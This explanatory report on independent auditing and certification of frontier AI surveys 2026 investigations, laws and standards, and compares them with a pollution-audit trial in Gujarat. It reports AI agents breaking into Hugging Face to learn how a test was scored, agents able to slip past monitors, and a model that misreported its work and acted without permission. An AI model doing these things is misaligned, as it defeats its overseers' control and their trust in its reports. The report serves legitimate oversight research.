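About two weeks later, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack, and they and OpenAI published reports in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

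Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one other researcher had two days at OpenAI at first, and six in the end, for the investigation. There was too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As with a test marked by an AI, it is hard to rely on such an analysis without knowing how often the AI errs.

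The attack probably influenced OpenAI more than the outside reports did. A week before those reports appeared, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

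None of the earlier assessments described above guaranteed that agents would stay inside a test environment. METR's June tests measured skill at software tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered the company's released models, and internal models only in some cases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, according to testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the attack involved an unreleased model, and the power to delay a release gives little protection against harm that a model does before it is released.

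Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both newer than the sabotage report that METR had reviewed by January.

Brundage and colleagues had described this gap, which they call *portfolio blindness*, in January. An audit can be accurate about a company's best-known product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Similarly, the triage vendor could hold a sound certificate for version 4 of its adviser while version 5, still in testing, broke into the hospital's records.

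Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously. An assessor might have learned more from interviewing those two employees than from running many more test cases.

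METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid oversight, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed all those affecting its live safeguards. The two nonprofits had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Outsiders can therefore hardly check this assessment, although it had the clearest practical effect of those in this section.

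### What outside testers add to system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and safety tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests for scheming, deception and attempts to undermine oversight, and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning. That kind of access may be becoming less useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

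Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, was due to have five business days to test Astra before its release, but it got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's work could support a claim about Astra's dangerous abilities, but SecureBio didn't test whether Astra follows its users' intentions.

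Evaluators disagree about how much such tests reveal about alignment. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. He added that it is very hard to learn much about other settings from test results. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

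According to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company was failing to prepare for launches with the care he considered necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

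OpenAI assessed its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so this was not a certification. Still, a company has little reason to invent a result that makes it give up a product, so the finding needs less outside confirmation than a pass would. OpenAI hopes to build later versions by training the same base model further. If a later version passes, an assessor should ask whether it became more honest or only learned to do well on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. New tests would help show which.

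### Safety cases

A test result supports a decision only with an argument about what the result means, and a safety case is that argument in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

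Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. The example below is adapted from four claims that the nonprofit Apollo Research is now examining at OpenAI:

- *Claim:* The model will not covertly undermine its developers' control while it works inside the company.
- *Argument:* Training did not reward such behaviour, demanding tests could not provoke it, the model has not attempted it so far, and its reasoning would have revealed an attempt.
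- *Evidence:* Training records, test results, logs of the model's work and trials of the monitoring system.

Writing the case out this way makes it easier to see which parts depend on others. For example, clean logs are weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. If a million logged actions show no attempts and the monitors catch every one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 attempts per million actions. If the monitors catch only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per million. The true rate could exceed either limit if the model could tell when the monitors were weak.

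On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of the procedure:

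1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model towards alignment, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
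4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company pauses every affected run.

Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. The dissenting report is a good idea because it gives somebody the job of looking for what the authors missed, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would therefore not replace a case for customers' use of the model.

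In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It has since called for shared rules under which every lab would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed agreed levels of ability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not set a pass mark, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

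### Embedded evaluators

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. *Embedded evaluators* work inside the company, where they can also study its records and talk to its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies endorsed outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord.

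Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given employee-level access to six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents.

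Control over publication was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators, while those it has worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

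Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three said they had acted within their responsibilities.

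OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found clear policy violations (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, evaluators could lose one of their best sources of information even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

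On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
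| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

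Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had asked in a letter for much more, including the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

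The contracts protect the assessors' conclusions to some extent. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee.

### Placing the assessments on a scale

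Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

- *AAL-1*: The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for all leading AI.
- *AAL-2*: The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
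- *AAL-3*: The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wider range of systems, processes and risks.
- *AAL-4*: The auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything important.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need methods that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues graded only one of the assessments below, the sabotage review, so the levels given for the others are approximate.

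| Assessment | Closest level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Below AAL-1 | Tests of public models, with little view of the companies behind them |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | AAL-1 | Brundage and colleagues' own grading |
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | AAL-1 | One model, with information that OpenAI selected |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Work on site, but for only six days and on one incident |
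| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Access to internal code and staff, but only for one system |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI assessed its own model |

The embedded assessments at OpenAI may examine particular models and tests in more depth, but AAL-2 also requires a view of the whole company, which none of the four contracts provides. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic could come closer to meeting that requirement if its six researchers can follow a problem from one team to another. Grading either company's audits would require knowing what the assessors asked to see and what the company refused.

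## What current schemes and laws certify

The assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic followed terms that each company negotiated with its assessors. A certificate needs a published standard, so that a buyer such as a hospital can look up what the vendor had to show. Several standards now exist, and lawmakers have begun to regulate who may audit AI companies. Most of these standards and laws cover either a company's procedures or a product's performance in tests, and none certifies that a system has the right aims.

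| Scheme or law | What it covers | Main evidence | Who assesses | How long it lasts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of its AI work | Documents, interviews, records | An accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | None by itself |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | Adversarial tests, review of controls | An approved auditor | One year, with quarterly retests | None by itself |
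| BSI's schemes of October 2026 | Biometrics, language-model applications or product risk management | Tests or review of procedures | BSI | Depends on the scheme | None by itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A product's compliance with the Act | Technical file, including test results | For triage, the vendor itself | Until a substantial change | Condition for sale in the EU |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Severe risks from the most capable models | Tests of the model | The developer and, with exceptions, outsiders | Developers update their reports | One way to show compliance with the Act |
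| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Qualifications, methods, independence | A state agency | Designated auditors report yearly | Audits stay voluntary, but courts can consider them |
| Illinois SB 315 and a federal draft bill | Developers of the most capable models | Independent audits | Outside auditors, with state licences under the federal draft | Audits twice a year under the federal draft | Audits become compulsory if in force |
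| White House accord | A company's own safety controls | Outside assessment of the controls | An assessor the company works with | No fixed term | None |

### Procedures and products

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. To be certified, a vendor must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, name who is responsible, keep records and correct the problems it finds. The certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. It returns every year for a shorter visit and repeats the full audit after three years.

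The standard sets no pass mark for the AI itself. Suppose one vendor allows its triage adviser to be wrong about 1% of patients, while another allows 10%. Both could get the certificate if they documented their reasons and kept to their own limits. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so a hospital should check its scope.

AIUC-1 applies to a single AI agent, a system that can take actions such as updating a patient's record. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also works on insurance for agents. Testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful advice or exceed its permissions, and an auditor reviews the company's controls. AIUC and the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, now offer the certificate together with SOC 2, a widely used examination of how well a company protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman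 CEO*, calls this a promising step, though her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from more demand for them.

Quarterly retests are frequent for certification, but if the vendor released a faulty update the day after a test, a department with 50,000 patients a year would see about 12,500 patients before the next test. A pass also means only that the testers' attacks failed, so an adviser that resisted every attempt to extract patient data could still put a stroke patient in the wrong category.

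BSI's new schemes cover high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, as Biometric Update reported in October 2026. The language model scheme is the most relevant to triage, but the hospital would need to know who decided which answers were correct. If the answer key came from a medical textbook, a high score would be weak evidence that the model agrees with the hospital's own triage policy, because the hospital might deliberately depart from the textbook when beds are short.

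### The CE mark

The triage adviser falls under special rules in the EU AI Act of 2024, which lists emergency patient triage as a *high-risk* use. A vendor of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. After a *conformity assessment*, the vendor signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

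For triage, the Act lets the vendor do this assessment itself. In ISO/IEC terms, the mark is therefore a declaration rather than a certificate, although a nurse who sees it might assume that an authority has approved the adviser. Under the Act, outside bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in certain products that already needed outside approval. The adviser would probably also count as a medical device, and EU medical device rules require an outside assessment of most software that informs treatment. A hospital should therefore ask which law the outside body applied and what it examined.

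Companies can make the assessment easier by following *harmonised standards*, technical standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that products following it meet the matching requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI standards, which was a main reason why EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because its requirements differ from the Act's, so the European bodies have been writing a separate standard for quality management.

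According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU's rules for high-risk AI now take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. Until the relevant date, a vendor can sell the adviser without an assessment under these rules.

The Act also contains requirements that nobody knows how to check rigorously. For example, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act specifies no standard for how faithful an explanation must be and no method for testing it. The vendor could highlight the words in the nurse's notes that supposedly led to the proposed category, and that might satisfy the Act even if the adviser had relied on something else.

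If the vendor substantially modifies the adviser, it has to repeat the assessment. The Act exempts changes that come from a system's continued learning in use, as long as the vendor described them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. Describing changes in advance is reasonable for small, predictable adjustments but difficult for a language model, whose behaviour can shift in ways its developer did not foresee.

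### The European code for general-purpose models

The adviser's vendor probably builds on another company's language model. If that model is among the most capable, its developer has separate duties under Article 55 of the Act, including testing the model adversarially and reducing *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice the Commission published in July 2025.

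Of all the texts in the table, the code comes closest to requiring an outside examination of alignment. It names people losing control of a model as a risk, and lists misalignment with human intentions or values among the possible causes. Developers that sign the code agree to evaluate their models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception matters because few organisations can do this work, and those that can are busy.

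The results go into a report to the European AI Office, which regulates these models but does not issue a certificate. The report also does not settle the hospital's question, because a model could be useless for building weapons and never resist its developers' control, yet still underrate heart attacks in women.

### California's independent verification organisations

California has chosen to regulate the assessors before requiring anyone to hire them. The idea comes from advocates of *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs, which are private assessors with official recognition. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, published by the model's main advocate, describes how they would work:

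1. A government sets goals, such as an acceptable level of some risk, after consulting the public.
2. It licenses several IVOs, which develop technical criteria for meeting those goals.
3. Companies can submit their AI systems voluntarily. Systems that pass get a seal of approval, and lose it if they stop meeting the criteria.
4. The government can reward certified companies, for instance with some protection against lawsuits, and it withdraws the licence of any IVO that fails to stay independent of the industry.

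Fathom argues that experts could update the criteria much faster than legislators can update a law, and that the seal would help safer companies win customers. The design relies on IVOs staying strict even though they compete to be hired by the companies they assess.

An early version of SB 813 followed this model closely, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. California's attorney general would have recognised private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued the developer of a certified system over an injury or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

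The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped this presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The state does not endorse any AI system, and no company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

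Under the early draft, a patient harmed because the adviser proposed the wrong category would have had to rebut the presumption that the vendor of a certified adviser had been careful. Under the final law, the vendor can present its audit, and the patient can answer that the auditor never tested crowded nights. The final law fits the strength of the evidence better, since 3,000 clean test cases should not settle what happened to one patient. But it also gives vendors less reason to pay for an audit.

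SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. An IVO can accept a fee at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set the conditions for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require IVOs to report how many systems they rejected or how often systems they approved later failed. A hospital would need those figures to judge how reliable a pass is.

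AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, applies to a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California will have to register from 2029. These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year.

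A draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as their work on it ends and start within days. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would prevent this.

Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. But a third California law from September, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to arrange independent audits of child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

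### The November recommendations

Newsom's executive order also set up a panel of four experts, who published their recommendations on 18 November. The experts want the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, from training to use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposals, state officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

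The panel also wants California to license IVOs and to consider choosing each company's assessor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies currently choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that assessors feel "soft pressure" to keep AI companies happy. If the state assigned the work, assessors could report problems without risking their next contract, but they would still need the company's cooperation to access its models and records.

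These recommendations are not law. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Supporters of independent assessment disagree about how much a legal requirement would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies might test their models mainly to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to get deeper changes from a company.

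Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A legal minimum could do a lot of good for biased error rates in triage, where an assessor can count the mistakes. For hidden objectives, it could lead to many passed tests from which assessors learn little.

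### Illinois, Congress and the White House

In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which resembles the transparency laws of California and New York but also requires independent audits, according to *A view from DC* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to undergo two audits a year by state-licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

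The federal draft would also protect the IVOs from liability. This could make them more willing to issue unfavourable reports, since developers would find it harder to threaten them with lawsuits. But it could also make them less careful, depending on how far the protection extends. If it covered claims by the public, a patient harmed by a wrongly approved adviser might be unable to sue the IVO that approved it. California's early draft gave the legal benefit to developers instead, which would have encouraged them to seek certification.

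The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, mentions alignment by name. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and use.
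- An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Alignment appears only in the first layer, which the company handles itself. The outsider's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The vendor of the triage adviser might have a monitor that flags every recommendation contradicting the written policy. An auditor could truthfully report that this monitor worked as intended even if the adviser tended to agree with tired nurses, which the monitor was never designed to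 detect.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai adds that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm would profit from stricter rules, but the accord's wording supports her. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, and the accord says some of its steps may later become law.

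### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu have made the broadest comparison of what such texts ask for with what outsiders can check. They collected 21 *governance instruments* (binding laws and voluntary codes and guidelines) from 2019 to early 2026. Seventeen are national or international instruments that appeared after 2019. The other four are included for comparison and include SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

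For each instrument, they estimated how much access to an AI system an assessor would need in order to produce the evidence that the instrument accepts. They used a scale with five levels:

1. *Behavioural*: the assessor can only put questions to the system and read its answers.
2. *Outside-the-box*: the assessor also sees documents, such as a summary of the training data.
3. *Grey-box*: the assessor can study some internals, such as activations, under restrictions.
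4. *White-box*: the assessor has the weights, the training data and the details of the training process.
5. *State-embedded*: officials use legal powers to get privileged access, as in China.

They then compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had in 2024 and 2025. An instrument was supposed to be coded green if evaluators had enough access, amber if they had too little but special arrangements could close the gap, and red if no tools in general use could close it.

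Of the 21 instruments, 16 were coded amber and three red: the EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 1047, and SB 53 (California's 2025 transparency law for the most capable models). A United Nations resolution got no code. Only AI Verify, a Singaporean set of tests and questionnaires, was coded partly green, because its claims are modest. Assessors can check whether a system is robust to specified inputs, or biased beyond a stated limit, by testing it from outside. The other half of its code is amber because the tests don't cover claims about deception and hidden objectives.

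The codes rest heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 codes against the original legal texts and relied mostly on secondary sources for the others. Eight codes also conflict with the stated rule. They are amber, but the instruments need only behavioural access and so should be green, because behavioural access is the lowest level on the scale and no evaluator can have less.

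SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same access code, behavioural plus documents, yet SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. The ratings seem to depend on what Seth and Sankarapu think each law is meant to establish. Under SB 53, developers must report how they assess catastrophic risks. The researchers read this as presuming that a developer can show its model has no hidden objectives, which outsiders cannot verify. Someone who thought the law required only an honest account of what the developer did could give the same text a much better rating.

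To test how sensitive the result was to their choices, they recoded the five most debatable amber instruments as green for the claims that ordinary tests can check. Of the 21 instruments, 17 still had a gap on at least one kind of claim. But the recoding kept the assumption that produces most of the gaps, which is that the instruments require proof that something hidden is absent. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether that assumption is right.

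The count of red and amber codes is therefore weak evidence about the laws. The distinction behind it is more useful because legislators can act on it. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws state what each kind of evidence can establish, and set different standards of proof for claims that ordinary tests can check and claims that something hidden is absent. The inventory also predates the employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in autumn 2026. If such access became routine, the codes for some instruments could improve without any change in the law.

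### A certificate for a single alignment claim

Seth and Sankarapu also sketch a certificate that would come closer to certifying alignment than any existing one. It would state that "the model reliably does X in situation C", where X is something an assessor can check for in each of a set of test cases. For the triage adviser, the claim might be that it "reliably disagrees with a nurse who underestimates how ill a patient is, in adult emergency triage".

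Besides ordinary test results, the vendor would have to supply the three kinds of internal evidence that Seth and Sankarapu favour, including a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The assessor would then try to reproduce the results in a sealed computing environment. Three rules would protect the outcome:

- An independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The vendor and the assessor can agree on stricter ones, but not on lower ones.
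- Both sides agree on a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single powerful AI chip, so that the assessor can't keep searching until something looks wrong.
- The assessor publishes the result even if the evidence fails to hold up.

One proposal is that by 2028 a developer could attach a certificate based on a 72-hour audit to its Article 55 documents. The simpler parts of the method are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models with more than 405 billion, sealed environments are still too slow and costly, and developers may be reluctant to hand over the model as it was before safety training.

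Auditors might be able to use a procedure like this one sooner under California's law, SB 813, which lets applicants for IVO status propose their own benchmarks and methods. The state agency would have to decide whether an applicant's procedure works, and it could start by asking how many deliberately flawed models the procedure had caught.

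## How certification has worked in other fields

Under most of the AI schemes described so far, a company chooses and pays its own assessor. Companies do the same in accounting, food safety and pollution control, where researchers have had far longer to study the effects. The best evidence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the pollution regulator changed how auditors got their work at a randomly chosen half of the participating factories and kept the old system at the rest.

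### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures what comes out of the factory's drains and chimneys, and reports to the factory and the regulator. Before the trial, every factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

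The low prices of audits suggested that many auditors skipped the work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.

The trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. At about half of them, the researchers changed four things together:

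- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

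Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did.

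The reform cut this excess by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. By these figures, at least a third of the passes under the old system were false, and at least about 8% under the new one. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So a regulator may be able to get more honest reports from the auditors it already has.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old system. Most of the drop came from cleaner waste water; the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The worst polluters improved most, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. These factories risked the most from an honest report, because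 the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports that emissions fell by 28%. It also reports that a computer program has randomly assigned auditors across the state since 2015.

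The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe the better-paid auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers, and without a fee that covers the cost of the work, an assigned auditor would still cut corners. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories when the bonus began, but not elsewhere, which is some separate evidence for the bonus.

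### Privacy seals and adverse selection

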